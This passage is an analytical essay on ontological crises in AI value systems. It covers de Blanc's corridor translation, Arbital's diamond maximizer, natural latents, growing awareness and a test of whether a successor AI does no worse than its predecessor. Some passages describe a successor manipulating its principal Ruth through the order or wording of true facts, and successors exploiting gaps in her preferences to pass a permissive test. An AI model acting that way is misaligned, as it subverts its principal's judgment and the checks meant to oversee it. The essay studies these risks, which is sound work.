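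With a good pair of maps, each model can predict what the other would. If we translate a location in the new model into the old model, apply the action "move right" there, and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for each action x, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The sensor readings should also match, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

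De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. For example, an agent at location 4 of the five-location corridor is certain to see that it is at neither end. If the translation gives this reading a probability of 90%, the divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 with natural logarithms. At 50% it is about 0.693, and at 0% it is infinite.

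The program looks for the maps that minimise the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

where the divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. (De Blanc's printed formula puts both maps around each sensor matrix, which gives matrices that can't be multiplied. The version above follows his description in words.)

The search starts from random maps and improves them step by step. It can get stuck at different solutions, so de Blanc ran it ten times and reported the best result:

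| Location in the new model | Counterpart in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

φ splits the middle location almost evenly between old locations 2 and 3 because favoring either one makes moves in one direction harder to predict. If φ matched new location 3 with old location 2 alone, it would fail on moves to the left. Moving left from old location 2 leads to the left end, but moving left from new location 3 leads to new location 2. The translation would therefore give the true result a probability of zero, making the divergence infinite. Matching new location 3 with old location 3 alone fails in the same way for moves to the right. If φ gives old location 2 a probability of *p*, the probability of the true result is proportional to *p* for a move to the right and to 1 − *p* for a move to the left. These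 two predictions add −log *p* − log(1 − *p*) to the divergence, a sum that is smallest when *p* is one half.

The even split is a compromise that loses information. De Blanc observes that translating a location from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original. This is a fair description of the old locations, each of which comes back as itself at least 85% of the time, but new location 3 does so only about 28% of the time.

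The agent evaluates a new location by averaging the old utilities of its possible counterparts. Location 5 gets a utility of 1 and the other four get 0, as de Blanc's first intuition suggested. The split doesn't affect the result, because both old locations involved have a utility of 0.

### Why the calculation chooses the end

The method reaches location 5 largely because the agent can see the ends. If new location 4 were the counterpart of the old right end, the translation would predict that an agent there sees the right end. But an agent there sees neither end, so the divergence is infinite. This rules out the alternative that de Blanc mentions, rather than merely ranking it below location 5.

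But this only identifies the map that predicts best, and the programmers may have cared about something else. They may have wanted the agent at the end of the corridor, to keep it out of the way. Or they may have wanted it beside a door three steps from the left end, and believed the corridor also stopped there. Both wishes correspond to location 4 in the four-location model, so the programmers had no reason to say which they meant.

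De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and time steps of different lengths, and how to search efficiently for maps between larger, structured models. In a 2011 LessWrong thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought the problem involves so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions.

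De Blanc treats each model's own predictions as the true distribution and the translated ones as the approximation, though the paper gives no reason for this choice. The penalty is therefore infinite when a translation assigns zero probability to something possible in the model, but finite when it assigns some probability to something impossible in the model. If the distributions were swapped, the even split would have an infinite divergence, because it gives some probability to moves that are impossible in the new model.

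### A handover in the corridor

Suppose the predecessor's program starts at the left end and moves right three times. This would reach the goal in a four-location corridor, but the real corridor has a fifth location, and the program stops at location 4. The successor knows about the fifth location and makes one more move. Is the successor's result worse than the baseline?

Under de Blanc's computed translation, location 5 has a utility of 1 and location 4 has 0, so the successor passes both tests. Under the alternative, which places the goal one step short of the end, the utilities are swapped and the successor fails both.

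If we don't know which translation is right, we can treat the two as a utility set and require dominance.

| Successor's location, against the baseline | Goal is the right end | Goal is one step short | Both translations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, against 4 | better | worse | no verdict |
| 5, against 3 | better | equal | passes both tests |
| 4, against 3 | equal | better | passes both tests |

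So the tester can still judge some successors without deciding what the goal meant. For example, if the predecessor would have made only two moves, a successor that goes to location 5 passes the strict test whichever translation is right. Adding a third translation, in which locations 4 and 5 both count as the goal, would not change the table, because its utility function is the sum of the other two.

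The baseline also depends on how the predecessor was programmed to reach the end of the corridor. A predecessor that kept moving right until it reached the end would stop at location 5 without any help. Starting from the left end of a four-location corridor, this program does the same thing as the one with three fixed moves, so the programmers might have chosen either. If they chose the program that keeps moving right, a successor that goes to location 5 matches the baseline and passes both tests. The tester therefore has to know how the predecessor would have acted in a world that differed from its model.

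One way to handle the probabilities in De Blanc's map is to treat them as ordinary uncertainty and average over the possible translations. If the goal had been old location 2, new location 2 would have a utility of 1 and new location 3 a utility of 0.503. A baseline with a 40% chance of ending at location 2 and a 60% chance of ending at location 4 would then have an average utility of 0.4. A successor that always goes to location 3 scores higher and passes both tests.

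But the 0.503 comes from a compromise between two predictions. The agent already knows everything about the corridor, and there is no further fact about whether new location 3 is old location 2. Suppose we use two functions instead. The successor scores 1 on the function that counts location 3 as the goal and 0 on the one that doesn't, against a baseline of 0.4, so the functions disagree and there is no verdict. Averaging turns a choice that nobody made into a preference, much as forced answers did for the old gardener.

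### Recovering the old goal

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The goal looks easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas in AI alignment, supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. When the agent discovers nuclear physics, the common-sense response is to treat a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula. De Blanc's method may count as a candidate, but it needs a full list of states for both models, and nobody could write one for the physical world.

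The problem could also arise long before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would not model most things atom by atom. It might think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it discovers that they consist of something else.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes as a default rule for these cases that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X. Suppose someone values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under the default rule, she accepts that heat is this motion and values a warm summer as much as before, rather than despairing that the universe contains no basic property of heat.

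The rule is harder to apply if she had treated the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing. They turn out to be physically different, so she has to decide whether to carry the value over to one or both. The corridor raises the same problem, because the old model did not distinguish "the last location" from "three steps from the left end".

A discovery can also split a category that once seemed simple. After discovering neutrons, the diamond agent has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds but is heavier. Suppose the predecessor would have made 100 tonnes of ordinary diamond, and the successor makes 90 tonnes of ordinary diamond and 30 of carbon-14 diamond. The successor's total is 120 tonnes if carbon-14 counts and 90 if it doesn't, so the test has no definite result. With 105 tonnes of ordinary diamond and 15 of carbon-14, the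 successor would pass the strict test under either definition. A successor that knows about the ambiguity can often avoid it this way, but with some loss of output.

Sometimes the better repair is to return to what people valued before they adopted the old theory. Suppose the person who valued warmth had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and so valued the fluid. When physicists show that caloric doesn't exist, she could look for whatever most resembles it, which might be electricity. It seems more sensible to drop the theory and return to her original feeling about warmth. In the corridor, the equivalent is to ask why the programmers wanted the agent at the right end. If they mention the door, the goal is location 4, although de Blanc's map gives location 5.

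Arbital recommends that an agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of optimising an average over the possible meanings. To do that, the agent must find its programmers in the new model. If its instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, it can't identify them. A commenter replied that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. This seems right for an agent that learned the concept from experience, but less so for one whose designers wrote the definition by hand.

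### The human version

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics, the utility function can't process the new input, and the robot crashes.

Wei Dai thinks that people are in a similar position, because our everyday models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic. We think of pain almost as a label attached to a person, and a person can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "self" differently. A model that only lists particles has no such labels. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises gives the loss of faith in God as a clear human example, but Wei Dai considers that a mild case at most, because someone who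 stops believing in God still has a model with people and objects in it.

People mostly avoid the crisis by keeping their old model and adding rules for when to consult physics. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a chip without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. Wei Dai calls this approach clever but doubts that it will keep working if people can make many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

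A predecessor could use the same strategy in a handover by keeping its old categories for judging results and letting the successor use any model for prediction. In the corridor, the predecessor would ask only whether the agent sees the right end, which gives location 5. This works as long as the successor's results still fall clearly into the old categories.

Wei Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists. Evolution put our models together from various parts, and many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so perhaps no translation would satisfy them. One commenter replied that the problem instead has too many solutions, because many different goals remain even if we require that the robot still collect change in its original house.

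If there are many translations, the utility set is large and a never-worse test is often inconclusive. If there are none, the set is empty and any successor passes. It passes the strict test because "at least as good as the baseline according to every function" is trivially true when there are no functions. It also passes the permissive test, since no function can rank the baseline higher. A tester who discards translations one by one for being arbitrary should therefore stop before discarding the last, or suspend the test if none is acceptable.

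### Agents that never replace their model

A Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can't have an ontological crisis of this kind. It starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. Evidence shifts probability from one hypothesis to another but never adds a hypothesis to the list. If the utility function covers every hypothesis on the list, it still applies no matter what the agent learns.

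De Blanc's own proposal for real systems is close to this. The programmers would write a utility function for one model they understand, and a procedure would translate it to all the other models in the agent's prior before anyone switches the agent on. De Blanc describes an agent that abandons one model for another only to simplify the explanation. So the objection is correct about when the translation has to happen, but the translation is still necessary. If the prior includes corridors of four and five locations, somebody must decide in advance what the goal is in each.

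The alternative is a prior that includes only models in which the goal is already defined. Arbital describes a diamond-maximising agent with such a prior, called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Our universe isn't one of them, so the simplest explanation the agent can give for quantum experiments is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It would then try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

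The corridor has a small version of this. Suppose the agent considers only four-location corridors but allows a slight chance that a move fails. Starting at the left end, it moves right and sees the right end only after the fourth move. It concludes, on every trip, that one of its moves failed. It would judge that the predecessor's three moves led to location 3 and that a successor which makes a fourth move reaches the goal. The successor passes, which agrees with de Blanc's translation, but only because the false explanation happens to treat the end of the corridor correctly, and we have no similar protection in the diamond case.

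Arbital points out that an agent that assigns no probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one whose utility is constant across all of them. With a constant utility, every real-world outcome would tie with every other, and even a disastrous successor would pass both never-worse tests because they accept ties. A tester who fills in a missing utility with zero to keep a program from crashing makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

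### Concepts that carry over between models

Some goals may survive a change of model better than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts will have a counterpart in another agent's model. Their two agents are Alice and Bob, who here can be the predecessor and the successor. Each explains two observations, X₁ and X₂, by means of a *latent variable*, a quantity that doesn't itself appear in the observations. Call Alice's latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell assume two conditions:

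- *Agreement on observables*: both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: for each agent, the latent variable fully explains the connection between the observations. Once we know its value, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.

They prove that Alice can then guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses, exactly when a third condition holds:

- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the value of Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

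A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. It carries over to Bob's model because any information shared by X₁ and X₂ has to pass through Λᴮ. Redundancy means that both observations contain the value of Λᴬ, so Λᴮ must contain it too. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation, and Alice's Λᴬ would then be lost unless X₁ determined it. The same argument applies to X₂.

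Temperature is one of their main examples. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature precisely from any medium-sized chunk. If two chunks are far enough apart, their detailed states are approximately independent once we know the temperature. So temperature is approximately a natural latent.

This partly answers de Blanc's original problem. If the quantum model predicts the same things about separate chunks of gas as the classical one did, and fully explains how they are connected, it must contain something that approximately determines the temperature, even if it contains no atoms. A goal defined by what separate chunks of gas have in common would therefore be more likely to carry over to the new model than one defined by the movement of atoms. However, the theorem doesn't give the agent a way to find temperature in the new model. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still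 have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents.

The theorem also holds approximately, with the leftover uncertainty measured in bits of entropy (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch. The two medians nearly always agree, so someone who knows the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

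Nearly all the uncertainty behind this average comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, where the median is close to a toss-up. If a successor can choose its coins, it may choose mostly from that narrow range, and the small average error will then be a poor guide to its results. An approximate guarantee covers the situations that the models predict, but a more capable successor may bring about different ones.

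An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that we can calculate from either, and are independent once we know it. We can arrange this in the corridor in two ways. Suppose first that the agent has two cameras, each showing whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Somebody places the agent in one of these three positions with equal probability. Both models then predict the same readings, and the position shown by the cameras is a natural latent. The cameras show the right end at location 4 in the old model and at location 5 in the new one, so the theorem supports de Blanc's translation.

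Nothing similarly guarantees that Bob's model will distinguish old locations 2 and 3, because neither camera's reading differs between them. Bob could use the camera reading itself as his latent variable and predict both cameras perfectly without distinguishing the two locations. If the predecessor's goal had been to stand at location 2, the successor's model might not represent that goal.

Suppose instead that the cameras are replaced with two step counters that show the distance from the left end, and that somebody always places the agent between zero and three steps along. Both models again predict the same readings, and the number of steps is a natural latent. Old location 4 corresponds to new location 4, because the counters show three at both. The successor's move to location 5 takes it outside the range where both models make the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't determine what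 location 5 corresponds to.

The same location in the old model therefore carries over to location 5 or location 4 in the new one, depending on which instruments define it. If the agent has a camera and a counter, the old model predicts that the camera will show the right end exactly when the counter shows three, while the new model predicts this when the counter shows four. The models no longer agree on the observations, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a goal defined by both instruments. To compare location 5 with location 4, the tester has to find out from the principal which instrument the goal was about.

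## Options on which the predecessor has no view

Ruth, a retired surveyor, keeps her own letters, diaries, photographs and a few hours of recorded speech. She ranks ways of preserving them by how much a later reader could learn about her, scored here out of 100. Binding the paper originals scores 40, and scanning everything, as she does now, scores 50. She hands the job to an AI system that could make better scans and transcribe her handwriting, which would score 60. It could also offer a running copy of her mind, which would score 80 as a record because it could answer questions about things she never wrote down.

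Ruth has never thought about a record that might think or feel. Her old concepts still work, so unlike the agent in de Blanc's corridor, she doesn't need to translate her goal into a new model. She can say that a copy that remembers her first school is better than one that doesn't, because it is a fuller record. But she can't say whether the copy should run all day or for an hour a year, because nothing she has wanted bears on the question. Her case differs from that of the chess player who couldn't evaluate a queen sacrifice, because that player knew she wanted to win.

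A tester could count the undefined feature as a failure or as a pass. The tester could also extend Ruth's preferences using the features that copies and scans share, or explain the copy to Ruth and ask her.

### Counting the undefined as failure or as a pass

The strict test counts undefined preferences as failures. The successor may make better scans, but it may not make a copy or do anything else that Ruth lacks the concepts to judge. This protects her against a copy that suffers, but it also rules out many of the successor's best ideas, just as the same policy would have ruled out the first recording of a person's voice a few generations earlier.

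The policy also treats the baseline as neutral, which it may not be. If the copy would have had a good life, refusing to make it means nobody has that life. Ruth also has no view on whether that matters.

The permissive test counts an undefined comparison as a pass, so a successor can make up for any loss by adding something new. Suppose a cheap method of copying destroys most of the letters and produces a copy with a poor memory, for a score of 10. Ruth would reject a set of scans that scored 10, but she can't rank the poor copy against her present scans, so the permissive test accepts it. If a later successor deletes the copy and keeps the few remaining letters, that change passes too, and Ruth ends up with far less than she started with. The gardener's plot declined in the same way, but those successors had to use an existing gap in the preferences, while a successor that can invent features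 can create a new gap whenever it needs one.

### Extending the old preferences by shared features

The economist Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966 that standard consumer theory couldn't deal with new goods. Even a theorist who knew all of someone's preferences among the old goods could infer nothing about that person's preferences once a new good was added. Karni and Vierø quote his verdict that a theory which can't use such information is "a remarkably empty one". Lancaster proposed assuming that people value the characteristics of goods, so that a new good is often a new combination of familiar characteristics.

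This works for the better scans, which have more of what Ruth already values. The running copy has those characteristics too, but it adds one that she has never valued or disvalued. Let *g* be the improvement in the known features, which is 30 for the copy, and let *x* be the value of the new feature on the same scale. The total change is g + x. If *x* could lie anywhere between −k and k, then:

- The strict test accepts the option if g + x ≥ 0 for every possible *x*, which means g ≥ k.
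- The permissive test accepts the option unless g + x ≤ 0 for every possible *x*, which means g > −k.

| Option | *g* | *k* = 20 | *k* = 50 | No bound on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 30 | passes both tests | passes only the permissive test | passes only the permissive test |
| Poor copy, most letters destroyed | −40 | fails both tests | passes only the permissive test | passes only the permissive test |

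If *k* has no bound, the strict test rejects every option that has a new feature, no matter how much it improves the known features, and the permissive test accepts every such option, no matter how much damage it does. Extending the old preferences therefore improves on the first two policies only if the tester can find a bound on *k*.

For the strict test, Ruth needs only a lower bound. If she could show that running the copy is never worse than −20, the copy would pass, even if she had no idea how good it might be. She might try a one-day trial, so that anything bad about running the copy would last only a day. But ending the trial means switching off a running mind, and she has no view on that either.

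Ruth's past choices involving the unknown might also provide a bound. In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2016) use a person's choices to assign a utility to consequences she can't yet imagine. Suppose Ruth could choose between scanning, which scores 50 for certain, and an untried process that scores 60 but has a 10% chance of some consequence nobody has thought of. If she is indifferent, that consequence has a value *c* such that 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × *c* = 50, so *c* is −40. This value is informative, but it reflects her attitude to surprises in general, both wonderful and dreadful. The strict test requires a bound on how bad this particular one could be.

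The formula also assumes that the new feature doesn't change the value of the old ones. Ruth has always preferred an accurate record of a painful year to an inaccurate one, but a running copy that remembers the year accurately may suffer from it. In that case, improving a known feature makes the new feature worse, and the tester can't evaluate *g* and *x* separately and then add them.

### What stays fixed when someone learns of a new possibility

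So far we have assumed that Ruth's old comparisons stay the same when she learns that copies are possible. Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of discovery under the name "growing awareness". Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose the best-known model. It starts from a list of acts and a list of consequences, and defines a state of the world by which consequence each act would have. If Ruth can scan her records or bind them, and they can survive or be lost, there are four states. In one, the records would survive if she scanned them but be lost if she bound them.

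When Ruth learns of a third consequence, a running copy, the number of states grows from 2² (four) to 3² (nine). If she had instead learned of a third preservation method with the same two consequences, each old state would have split in two, giving 2³ (eight) states.

In the model, her ranking of lotteries over the old consequences doesn't change, so if she preferred a 90% chance of survival to an 80% chance, she still does. The relative probabilities of the old states don't change either. Suppose she gave the four states probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and now gives the five new states 30% between them. The old probabilities must fall to 42%, 14%, 7% and 7%, which are still in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1 : 1. This is the reverse of Bayesian updating, in which ruling out a possibility makes the remaining probabilities grow in proportion.

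Karni and Vierø leave the probability of the new states open, and point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's first probabilities come from either. Their model also doesn't restrict the utility of the new consequence. But it requires the person to have a complete ranking at each level of awareness, so as soon as Ruth knows that a running copy is possible, she must be able to compare it with everything else. A tester therefore can't use the model to decide what to do about someone who hasn't formed a view of the new option.

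Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the relative probabilities need not stay fixed. In one of their examples, your partner has said she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just close friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning your birthday party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, and your reasoning is sound. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson present a simpler case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You think that the tails side of a ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so you consider heads and a lion equally likely on a toss. When you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, a lion becomes less likely than heads.

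Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs must stay the same after a discovery. The ratio of two probabilities does stay the same if the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison, but they accept that this follows from how they define irrelevance.

Others have tried to save more of the standard theory. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates becoming aware of new possibilities from extending one's beliefs to them, and argues that cases like Mahtani's require a theory of the first step before anyone can state a rule for the second. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox Bayesian view that a new possibility refines one that was already there. On that view, Ruth's list always included "something else happens to my records", and the copy is part of it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can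 make sense of a possibility whose content she can't specify. Even if she can, a probability for "something else" doesn't give Ruth an opinion of running copies.

This dispute about beliefs affects the test because beliefs connect methods to results. Suppose Ruth learns there is a 40% chance that somebody will use her scans to make a running copy without asking, and that nobody could do this with bound paper. If we ignore any further gain to the record, scanning is now worth 50 + 0.4*x* and binding is still worth 40, so binding is better if *x* is below −25. Ruth used to rank scanning above binding without hesitation, but now she has no view on that either, although neither method is new to her.

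Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't prevent this, because it holds fixed Ruth's ranking of results but not her ranking of methods. A tester who has written down "scans are better than paper" therefore needs to know whether Ruth was ranking results or methods.

The same discovery makes the copy easier to accept, because the baseline now carries part of the same risk. The copy is worth 80 + *x* and scanning is worth 50 + 0.4*x*, so the difference is 30 + 0.6*x*, which can't be negative if *k* is 50 or less. Before the discovery, the copy passed only if *k* was 30 or less. The tester has to bound the difference between the two options, and features they share partly cancel out.

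**Consequences nobody has thought of.** Unlike Ruth, who knows which feature she has no view on, the people DiGiovanni (2025) considers in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. They want to do the most good for everyone, however distant. DiGiovanni argues that their intuitive comparisons don't account for these futures precisely enough, and replaces ordinary expected value with an imprecise version, under which they can't compare any strategy with any other. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, includes the premise that we understand the possible consequences of any two actions too coarsely to compare the actions.

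In the formula, *k* is then so large that no known gain reaches it. This would apply to the better scans as well as the copy, since they may also have distant effects nobody has imagined.

But Ruth ranks scans by what a reader could learn from them, not by how much good they do for everyone, so she can still compare them. An AI predecessor whose goal is to benefit the whole world would find it much harder to compare its options than one that looks after an archive.

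The reply *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* reads DiGiovanni's normative premise as a claim about what a better-informed evaluator would say, and points out that we can reach that evaluator's verdict indirectly. For instance, Ruth might trust a friend who has studied copies for years, even if she can't list the consequences herself. Deciding this way would be reasonable, but it already replaces her preferences with those of someone who knows more.

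### What an explanation can't supply

Explaining the copy to Ruth and letting her decide seems natural. The successor could tell her how the copy would spend its time, who could talk to it and what is known about whether it would feel anything. She could then imagine what it would be like and form a view.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that this way of choosing fails when people decide whether to have a child. In Paul's view, neither becoming a parent nor staying childless is a rational choice if you base it on what you think being a parent would be like for you. According to Villiger, in *Transformative Experience*, the experience teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, and can also radically change your point of view.

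If Paul is right, Ruth could learn what she needs to know only by having the experience, so a longer explanation wouldn't solve her problem. A prospective parent can at least talk to parents, but Ruth may be the first person anyone has offered to copy. It is also unclear whether the experience of being the copy would be hers.

The argument doesn't support the strict test. If Ruth refuses because she imagines the copy's life as bleak, her refusal is as badly founded as an acceptance based on imagining it as pleasant. She could still decide on other grounds, such as what the copy would do for her grandchildren.

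*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences often resemble ones we have had, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable they would be. Ruth once spent four months in hospital, where she could do little except talk to visitors. She has also lived alone, and knows how a week without conversation feels. Suppose these memories lead her to think that running the copy would be worth something between −20 and 50. She now has a lower bound, which the shared features couldn't give her, and the strict test accepts the copy because the known gain of 30 is more than the largest possible loss of 20.

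The closer the resemblance, the more the bound can be trusted. A copy paused for a year between conversations, or run at a hundred times normal speed, is not much like a patient in a hospital bed. The reply also deals mainly with what new experiences teach us, and much less with how they change what we want.

That change raises a different problem, which the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes as a question of which self to consult. Should a career-driven woman who is considering motherhood ask herself as she is now, or the family-oriented person she expects to become? In Ruth's case, a copy that has been running for a year may well be glad that it exists. If its approval counts, a successor can pass the test by making minds that approve of having been made. But Ruth had no view before the copy existed, so the test can't rely on her earlier view alone.

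### An answer that the old preferences didn't contain

Suppose that Ruth listens to the explanation anyway and gives an answer. Steele and Stefánsson's principle of *Preference Awareness Reflection* gives a reason to take her answer seriously. If you predict that all that will happen between now and some later time is that you become aware of more possibilities, you shouldn't also predict that your ranking of two options will change. So if you expect to prefer the copy once you understand it, you should prefer it now. Someone who violated the principle would be willing to pay to stop her later self, who knows more, from choosing.

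The principle uses averages. Suppose Ruth thinks a full explanation is equally likely to lead her to value the new feature at 30 or at −50. The average is −10, so with the known gain of 30 she expects to favour the copy by 20 points, and the principle implies that she should favour it now. A tester who required Ruth to favour the copy under both valuations would reject it, because if she valued the feature at −50, she would put the copy 20 points below the baseline.

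However, Steele and Stefánsson, citing Paul's work, exclude changes deep enough to alter the person's fundamental values. This exclusion is sensible, but it means the principle may not apply to the most radical options a successor can offer.

Even where it applies, asking Ruth after an explanation is a different test from the never-worse test. When she handed over the job, her preferences didn't cover the copy. If she says yes after the explanation, her answer comes from preferences she formed while listening. The tester is now testing for reflective endorsement, which depends on what Ruth would approve of once she knew more.

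A tester can check whether the explanation only added to Ruth's old preferences by asking her to rank paper, scans and better scans before and after it. If the rankings have changed, the explanation also altered her old preferences. If they haven't, the tester still can't conclude that the old preferences determined her answer about the copy, because two explanations can leave every old ranking unchanged and produce opposite answers.

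**The order of the explanation.** Suppose there are two things to tell Ruth about the new feature: the copy could comfort her grandchildren, and it might be lonely. If she heard each alone, she would value the comfort at 40 and the loneliness at −60. Like many people, she gives more weight to what she hears first, and she counts the second point at half its value.

| What she hears first | Value of the new feature | Total change, with *g* = 30 | Her answer |
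|---|---|---|---|
| The copy could comfort her grandchildren | 40 − 30 = 10 | 40 | yes |
| The copy might be lonely | −60 + 20 = −40 | −10 | no |

Ruth hears the same true facts both times. Neither order affects her ranking of paper and scans, so the tester can't use her old preferences to show that one order is correct. A successor that aims to make copies can therefore lead her to favor them without lying, by mentioning the grandchildren first.

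**The wording of the explanation.** Ahn and Ergin, whose theory Karni and Vierø summarise, model a person whose judgement depends on how the possibilities are divided up. The probabilities she gives to the parts of an event may add up to more than the probability she gave to the whole. Suppose Ruth gives "the copy goes well" a weight of 9 and "something goes wrong with it" a weight of 1, which makes the probability of trouble 10%. If the successor instead lists theft, neglect and a corrupted memory, she might give each a weight of 0.6. Trouble then has a weight of 1.8 out of 10.8, or about 17%. Suppose also that running the copy brings a known gain of 30 points, that trouble would lose her 240, and that nothing else about running it matters to her. Under the short description her expected loss is 24 points, so she accepts the copy, but under the long one it is 40, so she refuses.

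Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests how a designer might handle such disagreements. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where these extrapolations agree. For Ruth, this means predicting her answer under every reasonable order and wording, and making the copy only if she would always say yes.

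This is again dominance over a utility set, but each function now comes from a different explanation. In the example with the grandchildren, the lowest value she would give the new feature is −40, so a copy whose known features improved by at least 40 would pass. Reflection has put a bound on *k*, but the bound is only as reliable as the list of explanations. If no explanation mentions that someone might run the copy ten thousand times at once, none of the extrapolated Ruths will have considered it.

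This case also poses a practical problem, because the most accurate way to predict what Ruth would say after years of thought might be to run a copy of her mind and let it think. That would require making the copy before knowing whether to make it.

Joe Carlsmith raises a more general doubt in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and it isn't clear that any fact makes one of them right. One idealised Ruth might have spent her extra years reading philosophy, and another might have spent them talking to copies. If they disagree, Ruth can't settle it by consulting a third idealised self, because somebody would have to choose how to idealise that one too. At some point Ruth, as she is now, has to decide which of them to listen to.

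Requiring all the idealised versions of her to agree avoids having to choose one, but the more versions we include, the less they are likely to agree on. When they disagree, the tester still needs a default. The obvious default is to keep the scans, but that brings back the strict test's bias towards the baseline.

### Letting the successor do the reflecting

A more radical proposal is to let the successor think about what matters and act on its conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. The post argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change in response to moral argument, but only after those systems have shown that they are aligned, consistent, good at philosophy and reliable in less important decisions.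 The systems should then pursue objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection.

Running copies matter greatly to the post's argument, because Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital. Suppose the successor could run a million copies of Ruth, each with a life barely worth living. According to totalism, which judges a population by its total welfare, this could be a great improvement. According to critical-level theories, an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so these lives could make the world worse. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people who get such questions wrong could lose almost all the value the future might have, and that reflective AI systems are more likely to get them right.

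In the post, Bentham's Bulldog also objects to keeping present values in charge. If an earlier society, such as ancient Egypt, had been able to fix its values forever, every later society would have inherited its mistakes. If nobody fixes values, they will drift over long periods, and Bentham's Bulldog would prefer careful reflection to guide the drift.

This is a good argument against making the strict test permanent. A rule that rejects every option Ruth lacks the concepts to judge locks in her concepts as well as her values, and a chain of successors under that rule would never do anything she couldn't have described. But the argument gives less reason to rely on the successor's reflection instead of Ruth's. Ruth could hear the explanation, think for a year and change her mind without handing the question to anyone else.

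The post argues that people should care where reflection leads by comparing them to someone about to drink a liquid she doesn't know is poisoned. She has a reason not to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew more. But she already wants to stay alive, and learning about the poison would only help her do that. Ruth has no existing aim that settles what to think about running copies, so the successor's reflection would have to supply the aim as well as the facts.

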